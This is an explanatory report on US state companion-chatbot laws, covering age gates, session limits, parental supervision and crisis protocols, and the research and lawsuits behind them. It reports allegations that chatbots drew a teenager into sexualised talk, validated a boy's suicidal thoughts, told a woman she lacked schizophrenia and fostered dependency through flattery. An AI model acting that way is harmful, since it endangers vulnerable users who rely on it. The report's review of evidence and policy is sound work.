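# Age gates, session limits and supervision for vulnerable users of companion chatbots

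## What are companion chatbots, and which restrictions are proposed for whom?

A companion chatbot is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that converses in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. Some operators, the companies that make chatbots available to users, offer them expressly for companionship. On Character.AI, for instance, people talk with fictional characters who may play a friend or a romantic partner. Other operators offer general assistants that people also use for companionship, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Since 2024, bereaved families have sued both Character.AI and OpenAI over the deaths of teenagers, and lawmakers have begun to restrict how minors, and to a lesser extent at-risk adults, may use companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted twelve US states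 with such laws by September 2026. Nine of the laws take effect only in 2027, so almost nothing is known yet about what they achieve.

### Two legal tests

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which includes having human-like features and "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The statute exempts bots used only for customer service, business operations or productivity tasks, video game characters that cannot talk about anything outside the game, and voice-controlled speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to stir the user's emotions.

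Most of the twelve states use some version of this relationship test. New York's is a little narrower because it also refers to whether the chatbot retains a user's history and starts conversations unprompted, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out. Colorado's law is broader. It covers any publicly accessible AI system that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction", according to the official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). This definition does not depend on social needs or lasting relationships. Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have similarly broad wording.

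If a student opens a ChatGPT account for help with homework, Colorado's test probably covers the account from the first algebra question, since the student types to the system and it answers much as a tutor would. An operator might contest the word "primarily", arguing that an assistant which drafts essays and writes code does not mainly simulate conversation. California's test depends on whether the same system could become a companion. ChatGPT can carry personal details from one conversation into the next, and if the student writes about being lonely, it will talk with them about it. In *Adam's Law*, two lawyers, Eichen and Leong (2026), read the definition as covering any chatbot that can recall past interactions and meet social needs when a user prompts it to, and they expect it to include some general-purpose chatbots. On that reading, ChatGPT is covered even if the student never confides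 in it. The exemption for productivity tools does not apply, because it protects only bots that people use for nothing else.

So a rule that lawmakers wrote for companion chatbots can also apply to a homework tool. A daily cap on a teenager's time with ChatGPT would count an hour spent on algebra the same as an hour spent confiding in the chatbot.

### Who counts as vulnerable

In this report, a vulnerable user is a person under 18 or an adult who is suicidal, psychotic, isolated or dependent on the chatbot. Dependence means relying on the chatbot so heavily that it begins to replace other people.

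Lawmakers have mostly argued from individual cases, including cases involving adults. A legislative staff analysis of California's AB 1064 quotes a woman whose sister had managed her schizophrenia with medication for years. After the sister began using ChatGPT heavily, she said it had told her she did not have the illness, and she stopped taking her medication. The analysis adds that such concerns are "magnified for children". An analysis of another California bill, SB 243, warned the Legislature that tactics for drawing users back into conversation can deepen dependency in people who are already lonely. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a lawsuit in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him further into his delusions. These anecdotes and allegations cannot show how common such harm is.

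Operators can try to check a user's age because it appears on documents, but no document records that someone is isolated or losing touch with reality. Such states show only in the conversation, if at all, and may come and go within weeks. This is largely why the statutes tie most of their restrictions to age. SB 243, for example, requires operators to refer suicidal users of any age to a crisis service, but it required break reminders only for users the operator knew to be minors.

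### The four kinds of measure

An age gate closes a product or feature to users below a set age. Connecticut's law includes a conditional age gate. According to Tobey and colleagues, an operator may not offer a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. California does not require operators to exclude minors, but its second statute, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, exempts those that do from nearly all the new duties. They must still carry out age assurance, meaning some method of establishing a user's age or age range, and publish a description of how they do so.

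Time limits can cap continuous use (a session limit) or total use for the day (a daily limit). Adam's Law sets a one-hour session limit and a two-hour daily limit for under-18s, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Most of the law's duties begin on 1 July 2027. SB 243 required a break reminder at least every three hours, which was much weaker because a user could dismiss it and carry on.

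Supervision gives another person, usually a parent, some control over the user's account or some knowledge of what happens on it. The limits in Adam's Law are on by default, and only a parent who links an account to the child's can change them. That parent can lengthen or shorten the permitted hours, and can switch the chatbot off for a child under 16. Supervision is much harder to extend to at-risk adults because they normally have no one in a parent's position.

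A crisis protocol is an operator's procedure for responding to signs of suicide or self-harm. SB 243 requires a basic version, in which the chatbot shows a referral to a hotline or text line when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Adam's Law goes further for minors. If there is a credible and imminent threat, the operator may either notify a parent whose account is linked or connect the child directly to a helpline such as 988, the US crisis line. The operator must notify a parent, where practicable, once it knows that the child has died or seriously self-harmed. These rules are looser than Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, which said operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

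Adam's Law also has rules about how the chatbot behaves, rather than who may use it or for how long. For example, operators must take reasonable measures to stop it from simulating romantic interest in a child or discouraging breaks. Because these rules start on the same day as the time limits, it will be hard to tell which of them made a difference.

### The Setzer and Raine cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who had been using Character.AI, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. Her lawyers call it the first wrongful-death suit in the United States against an AI company. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn her son into sexualised conversations, a claim that the ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit* states as fact. Her lawyers also argued, in effect, for supervision, stressing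 that Character.AI had few if any ways to protect him or to tell an adult how often he talked to the chatbot and about what (*Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother*, 2026).

No court ruled on whether she was right. In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle her case and several others. Fortune (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed and that the filings contained no admission of liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) noted that the judge dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause.

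Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Courthouse News, they say that ChatGPT began as their son's homework assistant and over several months became a confidant that validated his most self-destructive thoughts. They also allege that OpenAI's systems registered how serious the conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put engagement and session length ahead of safety (Fortune, 2025). The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) relies heavily on product liability claims that ChatGPT had a defective design and that OpenAI failed to warn of the danger. The case is therefore about missing safeguards as much as about any particular reply.

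On the day the teenager's family sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). Three months later, it denied in court that ChatGPT had caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI argued that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he first used it.

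Both sides therefore accept that he discussed suicide with ChatGPT, but they dispute whether its replies contributed to his death. *A Victory for Children*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office, presents the parents' allegation as fact when it says he died "after coaching by ChatGPT". If OpenAI's count is accurate, more than 100 referrals were not enough to save him, which is some reason to want a crisis protocol that brings in another person.

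A San Francisco Superior Court judge has combined twelve suits against OpenAI, including the Raines' (*Order Re*, 2026). The lawyers who asked for this argue that OpenAI fostered dependency by design, through persistent memory, human-like mannerisms, flattery and constant availability. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general filed their own suits, accusing OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). None of these suits has yet produced a finding of liability, and on 1 December 2026 KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

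Legislators acted before the courts ruled. California's governor signed SB 243 seven weeks after the Raines sued, and in September 2026 he signed Adam's Law, named after their son. Only four legislators voted against Adam's Law, and OpenAI supported it. Its provisions closely follow the families' complaints. It turns off persistent memory by default for minors, a feature the lawyers had objected to. It also caps long sessions, which the Raines had objected to, and provides for alerts to parents, after Garcia's lawyers objected that no adult knew. This match helps explain why these measures became law, but it isn't evidence that they work.

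### How a restriction would have to work

For an age gate or a time limit to reduce harm, four things have to happen in order:

1. The operator correctly identifies the user as someone the restriction covers.
2. The operator applies the restriction, and the user does not evade it.
3. The user's total use of chatbots falls, without displacement, which is a move to another product, account or device.
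4. Harm falls along with use.

A measure can seem to work reasonably well at every step and still achieve little overall, because fewer users remain affected after each step. As an invented example, suppose that 100 minors use a chatbot and the operator recognises 80 of them as minors. If 60 of those 80 stay within the limit and half of the 60 make up the lost time on a rival product, only 30 end up using chatbots less. Of those 30, only the ones whom the extra use was harming are better off.

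Operators can mistake a minor for an adult (a false acceptance) or an adult for a minor (a false rejection). California allows them to avoid the problem by giving every user the protections meant for children, but this also restricts adults until the operator knows that they are not children. Evasion can be as simple as borrowing a parent's phone. Displacement is also possible because the two-hour daily limit in Adam's Law covers only chatbots "under the operator's control", so a teenager who reaches the limit on ChatGPT can start again with another company's product.

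The link between use and harm may be the weakest of all. The Raines' case is based largely on what ChatGPT wrote to their son, and a dangerous exchange can happen within a one-hour session. Less use could also deprive some teenagers of helpful advice, including advice to talk to someone.

For a crisis protocol to work, the operator has to recognise the crisis, and the user or someone close to them has to act on the referral or alert in time. The operator does not have to recognise the user's age, and total use does not have to fall.

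## How strong is the evidence that companion chatbots harm young or at-risk users?

Researchers have surveyed users, followed them for months and run randomised trials. Most of this work is on adults, and it doesn't support a strong claim in either direction. In trials lasting up to four weeks, people who talked to a friendly chatbot for a few minutes a day became more attached to it, but their mental health barely changed. Heavy users tend to be lonelier than light users, though it is unclear how much of the difference the chatbots cause.

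### How many teenagers confide in chatbots

The best-known figure is that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion by spring 2025. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reported it from a survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17. The figure is high partly because the survey defined companions broadly. According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), the definition was "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", and tools like ChatGPT counted. Robb, a co-author of the survey, told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers may have confused companions with ordinary chatbots.

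Asking about particular uses gives much lower numbers. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in autumn 2025 with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. Pew asked the 64% who used chatbots whether they had ever used them for each purpose on a list. Of all the teenagers surveyed, 12% said they had used them for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (Hopelab, 2026) cites another national survey, by the Rithm Project, in which 18% of teenagers used AI for personal and relational support.

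The newest of these surveys, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), covered 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or just under a third of all the children surveyed. This is higher than Pew's 12%, probably mostly because the questions were worded differently. A child who once complained to ChatGPT about a maths teacher has discussed a personal problem, but might not call it emotional support.

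All these surveys count children who have done something at least once, and far fewer seem to rely on it. When Common Sense Media asked children whom they would go to first about their feelings, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and only 5% a chatbot. The chatbot share was 16% among the unhappiest children, who rated their happiness at six or lower, and 2% among those who rated it at nine or ten.

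The same survey found that 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media acknowledges that lonely children may be looking to AI for support, or that heavy use may be interfering with healthier ways to cope. The survey also counted reading Google's AI summaries as using AI, so this comparison is only loosely related to companionship.

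### The MIT and OpenAI trial

A trial can separate cause from coincidence, but only for what the researchers assign at random. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI with 981 participants, whose average age was 40. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three versions of ChatGPT with three kinds of conversation. One version used text, another a neutral, professional voice, and the third a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice. Some participants could talk about anything, while others got a daily prompt that was either personal, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, or impersonal, such as how historical events had shaped modern technology. Everyone was supposed to talk to the chatbot for at least five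 minutes a day.

The researchers used questionnaires to measure four outcomes:

- loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4
- time spent socialising with other people, from 0 to 5
- emotional dependence on the chatbot, from 1 to 5, meaning distress at being apart from it and a feeling of needing it
- problematic use, also from 1 to 5, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences

By the end of the trial, participants were on average slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. Both changes are weak evidence of the chatbot's effect, because no group went without one. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both.

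The differences between the groups were also small. People who used either voice version were a little less lonely and less dependent at the end than people who typed. Those given personal prompts were a little lonelier than those who chose their own subjects, but less dependent. These comparisons adjust for time spent, which the chatbot version affected. People typed for an average of 4.4 minutes a day but talked to the engaging voice for 6.2. Adjusting for something that happened after random assignment can bias the results, so they are weaker evidence of cause and effect than a direct comparison of the randomized groups.

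The result most relevant to designing a time limit is that people who spent longer with the chatbot each day finished the month lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. But the researchers did not randomise time; they set a minimum and let participants choose whether to continue past it. Someone having a bad month may talk to a chatbot for longer and also end the month lonelier, which would produce the same pattern even if the chatbot had no effect. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start, which accounts for people who were already lonely but not for people whose lives got worse during the trial. The result is therefore a correlation, although they wrote in one heading that usage "impacts" loneliness.

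Participants also spent little time chatting, an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28. Both figures are far below the caps in Adam's Law, so the trial is weak evidence about teenagers who spend whole evenings on Character.AI.

### Newer trials

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, randomised a chatbot's personality. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The team made it warmer or colder by a chosen amount using a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal activity. Of the five versions, the coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, professed emotions, claimed to have had its own experiences and acted as though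 it cared about the relationship. The team also randomised whether people discussed emotional matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot had access to their earlier conversations.

Participants became more attached to the warm versions than to the cold ones. On 100-point scales, they were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, felt 10 points better understood and were almost 6 points more eager to seek AI companionship again. But they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones at the first session and only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to addiction, in which people can go on wanting something that they like less and less. They found it in 23% of participants, and estimated one additional case for every 11 people who got both a warm chatbot and emotional conversations. The pattern is a trend in a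 person's questionnaire answers and is not a diagnosis.

This attachment did not noticeably help or hurt users' health. After a month, the researchers could detect no difference between the warm and cold versions in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or social health (loneliness and social contact). People who discussed emotional matters had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, but the gap was 0.06 standard deviations, which is very little compared with the ordinary variation between people. Compared with a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, the politics group had improved and the group who discussed emotional matters was no worse off. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the one-off or month-long study, but the comparison suggests that emotional conversations mostly failed to help rather than causing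 harm.

Two smaller trials also found little effect on average. In one, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 adults either chatted with Replika, a companion app, or played word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People who longed for company were more likely to see the chatbot as human-like, and people who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships. Because this measure combined good and bad effects, the result suggests which users may be easier to influence but doesn't show that they were harmed. The trial was also small enough that it could have missed a modest effect.

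Participants in the other trial were closer in age to the users lawmakers worry about. Researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. A student who talks to a chatbot instead of a friend may therefore stay lonelier than they otherwise would, even if the chatbot does no direct harm.

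### Studies that followed users for a year

A month may be too short for harm to build up. The longer studies give somewhat more cause for concern, but like the time result in the MIT trial, they are based on what people chose to do, so they can't establish that chatbots caused the harm.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for twelve months, asking them in four surveys how often they used chatbots for advice on life decisions, conversation or company. People who felt emotionally isolated at one survey tended to use chatbots more by the next, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated later. The second pattern appeared only when Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection,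 lonely people still turned to chatbots, but using chatbots did not predict a later loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory and advise caution. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that fewer than half of the 2,149 participants, 979, completed all four surveys.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how much people had made the chatbot part of their daily lives, used it for company and confided in it. People who scored high at the start tended to score high a year later, and high scorers at that point had lower wellbeing. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for most of the link between high scores and lower wellbeing.

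Zhang and colleagues measured wellbeing, time with other people and current chatbot use in the same follow-up survey, so their results do not establish that the chatbot crowds out friends and thereby makes people unhappy. Someone who had lost touch with friends for another reason might be unhappy and turn to Character.AI as a result. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later, and the indirect links were weak, at about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. Nearly two thirds of the original participants also dropped out.

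Confiding in the chatbot was also associated with lower wellbeing, which is surprising because confiding in people usually helps. In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, Zhang and Zhao suggest this is because a chatbot cannot confide in return and may respond badly to an emotional conversation. That is plausible, but it's also possible that people with more problems confide more.

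### Evidence of benefit

Many people say that chatbots make them feel better, and there is good evidence that they do in the short run. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked people to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. They measured loneliness with a short questionnaire just before and after. Among those who knew they were talking to a chatbot, loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 on a 100-point scale, about as much as among those who talked to a person. Watching YouTube made no significant difference, and people who did nothing became lonelier. The researchers excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited for failing comprehension checks, although they report that the results held when they included those who had failed the main check. In a second experiment, talking to a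 chatbot every day for a week consistently reduced participants' loneliness.

This contradicts the UBC trial less than it seems to. De Freitas and colleagues measured how people felt straight after a conversation, whereas the students in the UBC trial reported their loneliness after two weeks. A chatbot could cheer someone up each evening without leaving them any less lonely by the end of the month. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found that warm chatbots improved people's mood more than cold ones did, but that the advantage shrank over the weeks and never led to better mental health.

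A more serious claim is that companions sometimes prevent suicide. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% of them, about 30, reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. These reports deserve to be taken seriously, including by anyone considering a ban on companions. But the survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether those students would have recovered anyway. It also covered only current users, so people who had quit because Replika made things worse were unlikely to take part, and those who had died could not. The reports are some evidence of benefit, with about the same limits as the lawsuits that allege harm.

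### Does harm depend on time or on content?

Time limits protect people only if longer use does more harm, and rules about what a chatbot may say do so only if the harm comes from particular replies or a particular manner. The evidence for harm from content is somewhat better, because researchers have randomised content.

Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned how warm the chatbot was and what people discussed, so they can attribute the differences in attachment to those factors. Attachment developed with five to ten minutes of use a day, so a teenager could follow the same schedule without reaching the one-hour limit in Adam's Law. The evidence on time spent, however, comes from studies in which users chose how much to talk. Stronger evidence would require randomly assigning people to use chatbots less, as researchers have done with social media.

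Repeated conversations may matter even if session length doesn't. A separate group of 1,506 adults had only one conversation with Kirk and colleagues' chatbot. A month later, the chatbot's warmth had made no detectable difference to whether they wanted AI companionship, but it had made a difference among people who talked to it every weekday. A session limit would still allow those daily conversations.

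In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) advises lawmakers to address conversations about suicide rather than regulate time limits, but supports limits set by parents. The trials are consistent with that advice but don't prove it right.

Two trials seem to conflict on whether discussing personal subjects makes users more dependent on a chatbot. In the MIT trial, people given personal prompts became less dependent than people who chose their own subjects. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who discussed emotional matters came to rely on the chatbot more than people who discussed politics. Both results may be correct, since the comparison groups and questionnaires differed, but together they give little support to a content rule that simply steers teenagers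 away from personal subjects.

The evidence for switching off memory, as Adam's Law does by default for minors, is also thin. When Kirk and colleagues gave some chatbots access to earlier conversations, participants noticed and saw the chatbot as slightly more of a friend, but it made little other difference.

The case for restricting a chatbot's manner is stronger, since warmth did increase attachment. But attachment peaked with a moderately warm chatbot and fell with the warmest one, which people seem to have found off-putting. Toning down a very warm chatbot might therefore increase users' attachment to it. Kirk and colleagues also rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. They found that newer models tended to be warmer, and that the typical 2025 model was already fairly close to the level of warmth at which attachment peaked.

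No ethics board would let researchers expose people to replies like those the Raines describe in their complaint. Testers can instead pose as a teenager in crisis and grade the answers. This measures content directly, though it cannot show what a bad answer would do to a real teenager. Researchers can also survey children about what they have seen. Of those who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39% told Common Sense Media that a chatbot had given them information about where to find mental health support. The figure was 48% among the lonelier children in this group. The remaining 61% is not a failure rate, because many of those children may not have needed the information.

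A chatbot's replies might also become less safe as a conversation gets longer. If so, a session limit could prevent harm by ending the conversation before the replies become unsafe, even if long conversations with safe replies did no damage. The sessions in all of the trials were too short to test this.

### What is known about minors

There is decent evidence about how people under 18 use companion chatbots, but much less about the effects on them. The trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Guingrich and Graziano enrolled only adults, the average participant in the MIT trial was 40, and the UBC participants were already at university. The effects on a 14-year-old could be stronger or weaker than in these trials. Teenagers may be more easily drawn in, as lawmakers tend to assume, or they may treat a chatbot as a game and then stop using it. Older participants in the MIT trial were slightly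 more likely to become dependent, but that comparison was among adults and can't be reliably extended to children.

The surveys do show that some children have had bad experiences. Of the 9- to 17-year-olds in the 2026 Common Sense survey who used chatbots, 17% said one had shown or told them something not OK or not meant for their age. Only a third of those children told a trusted adult. One in five children who used AI, and 42% of daily users, said it would be hard to give it up for a month. But many of them were probably thinking of homework, since 85% of the children who used AI used it for that.

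Companion chatbots have not been proven to damage the average teenager's mental health. The possibility that they occasionally contribute to a catastrophe is harder to dismiss, because the studies would probably have missed such rare cases. To take an invented figure, suppose a chatbot pushed one user in 10,000 into a crisis. A trial with 2,000 participants would have about an 80% chance of seeing no cases, yet there would be about a hundred among a million users.

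### What is known about at-risk adults

The trials studied adults, and a few results concern isolated or dependent ones. In the MIT trial, people who formed attachments easily, or who tended to avoid their own emotions, were more likely to end up lonely. Those who had used companion chatbots before were more likely to become dependent. People who already socialised little did so even less after a month of personal conversations. But people who were already dependent became less so if they had personal conversations or used the engaging voice. Fang and colleagues looked at many such traits, none of them randomised, and a search like that usually turns up some patterns by chance.

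Isolated adults also seem to seek chatbots out, as Folk and Dunn found, so companion apps probably have a disproportionate number of them as users. Even a small harmful effect on lonely people would then be important, but loneliness among users would be a misleading sign of harm, because it may have preceded their use of the apps. Young adults are more likely than any older group to turn to chatbots for support, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, which is based on a February 2026 survey.

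These trials offer almost no guidance on adults who are suicidal or psychotic, because none of them set out to recruit such people. OpenAI has published estimates of how many of its users show signs of crisis, but these don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. The remaining evidence is conflicting individual testimony from the lawsuits and the Replika students.

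## What do the US state laws require?

All twelve states with companion chatbot laws require operators to maintain a crisis protocol and to tell users that they are talking to an AI. The laws differ most over minors. In most of these states, an operator has to give extra protection to a minor only if it knows or has reason to know the user's age. The newest laws, in California and New York, put much more pressure on operators to find out users' ages.

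Tobey and colleagues' count of twelve states dates from 1 September 2026. California and New York have each enacted a second law since then, but both were already on the list, so the total appears unchanged. A looser definition would include more states. Tennessee, for example, is not one of the twelve, but Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* lists two chatbot laws that Tennessee enacted in 2026, one of which makes it unlawful to train a chatbot to be manipulative. Most proposals fail. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, counted nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states this year.

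| State and law | Start | When protections for minors apply | Time rule or other main feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 law | 5 November 2025 | No extra protections for minors | AI notice every three hours |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Operator knows the user is a minor | Break reminder every three hours |
| California, Adam's Law | 1 January 2027; most duties 1 July 2027 | Operator must determine age or protect everyone | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes them |
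| New York, S9051B | 1 January 2027 | Always, unless the operator has checked that the user is an adult | No time rule; bars twelve features |
| Colorado | 2027 | Operator must estimate age | Covers almost any public chatbot |
| Georgia | 2027 | Operator must estimate age where sexually explicit content is a risk | Stronger response to repeated crises |
| Connecticut | October 2026 or 2027 (sources differ) | Operator offers the chatbot to minors | Bars chatbots capable of listed harms |
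| Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Washington | Hawaii in force; the others 2027 | In most, operator knows or has reason to know the user is a minor | AI notices, hourly for minors in Washington |
| Rhode Island | 2027 | No extra protections for minors | AI notice and crisis protocol |

The start date of Connecticut's act is uncertain because Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* gives 1 October 2026, while Tobey and colleagues put it in 2027. The act covers more than chatbots, so its parts may start at different times.

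### Reminders, bans and age estimates

SB 243 relies mostly on giving users information. For users they know to be minors, operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content, and show a break reminder every three hours. A teenager who chats for two and a half hours every evening would never see the reminder.

In other states, the reminders usually tell users that they are talking to a chatbot, without suggesting that they stop. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), some states require a notice every three hours for all users, and others require one every hour for minors. Washington requires both. Its law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), also goes further than the others by requiring operators to prevent chatbots from expressly claiming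 to be human to users of any age. These notices may do little about attachment, since people in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues felt less lonely after talking to what they already knew was a chatbot.

Connecticut's age gate applies only if a chatbot is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions. Tobey and colleagues describe the list of these interactions as broader than in other states. It includes offering mental health services, with tightly defined exceptions. Operators of language models will struggle to pass this test, because they can make a reply unlikely but can rarely show that it is impossible. ChatGPT, for example, will discuss anxiety with anyone who brings it up. A cautious operator could try to block such conversations for minors, but keeping minors out altogether would be easier to defend in court.

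Colorado's governor signed the state's law on 29 May 2026 (Colorado House Democrats, *Signed! AI Chatbot Protections Bill*, 2026). The law requires operators to use "commercially reasonable" methods to estimate a user's age. This presumably lets a small company do less than OpenAI, but the phrase doesn't specify how much less. The state's attorney general published draft rules on 11 August, and Eichen and Leong read them as accepting largely the same age estimation techniques as California. If the final rules do the same, an operator could build one age check for both states. Georgia imposes a similar duty on operators, but only where it is proportionate to the risk that a user will reach features that may generate sexually explicit content.

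The crisis protocols are the main part of these laws that protects adults as well as minors. Several states extend them beyond suicide and self-harm to dangers such as eating disorders or violence towards others. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require a stronger response when the signs are severe or keep recurring. In Oregon, if someone continues to express suicidal thoughts after a referral, the operator must draw on clinical best practices to decide what the chatbot does next. This requirement is sensible given OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times.

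### How Adam's Law works

Most of Adam's Law, a California statute that covers chatbots such as ChatGPT, will be in force in August 2027. According to the statute's text in GovBuddy, before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess the risk that it will cause children physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, a serious loss of privacy or unlawful discrimination. The operator must then take measures that reasonably reduce the risks it finds, and publish a child safety policy describing them.

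Next, the operator must either determine the teenager's age or give every user the protections meant for children. Under a separate California law, phones and app stores will pass apps an age signal, which the operator must use where it can. There may be no signal if the teenager uses ChatGPT in a web browser. The operator must then have "reasonably determined" that a user is not a minor, which is the standard in California's 2024 social media law. The state's attorney general was due to finish the rules for this by the end of 2026. Eichen and Leong report that the draft allows facial analysis and government identification, but not a user's own statement of age.

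Once the operator has identified the user as a child, the parental defaults apply. They limit sessions to one hour and daily use to two hours, turn off push notifications, and stop the chatbot from using earlier conversations in new ones. If no parent links an account, these settings stay in place until the user turns 18, so a 17-year-old gets the same two hours a day as a ten-year-old. The memory rule still lets operators use information they need to keep a child safe, and it lets 16- and 17-year-olds return to saved conversations as long as the operator does not build a lasting profile from them.

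The time limits still allow heavy use. The statute sets no minimum break between sessions, so a pause of a few minutes might be enough to restart the hour. Because the daily limit applies to each operator separately, a teenager with accounts at three companies could spend six hours a day with chatbots.

While the teenager is chatting, the operator must take reasonable measures to prevent fourteen kinds of behaviour by the chatbot. These include simulating romantic interest, claiming to have emotions, praising the teenager excessively, encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support and telling them to hide their use. Because the law requires only reasonable measures, a single flattering reply would not necessarily break it.

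If the child is in imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, the operator can choose between alerting a linked parent and offering a direct connection to a crisis line. An operator could comply by always choosing the crisis line, so a parent who has linked an account may not hear of the danger in time. An operator that alerts a parent must tell the child, and it should not alert the parent if doing so could put the child at risk of serious harm. Afterwards it must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, which would preserve them as evidence if the family sued.

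Operators already in the market must have an independent audit by 1 January 2029 and another every two years. Those with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, which probably covers many specialist companion apps. The audits must describe how operators tested their safeguards, which could provide some evidence of whether the safeguards work, but the public will see only a high-level summary.

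### The gap between January and July 2027

Adam's Law appears to remove California's existing protections for minors six months before it replaces them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its first section deletes the three duties that SB 243 imposed on operators who knew a user was a minor. The new safeguards, including the time limits, begin on 1 July, and the statute has no clause keeping the old duties in force until then.

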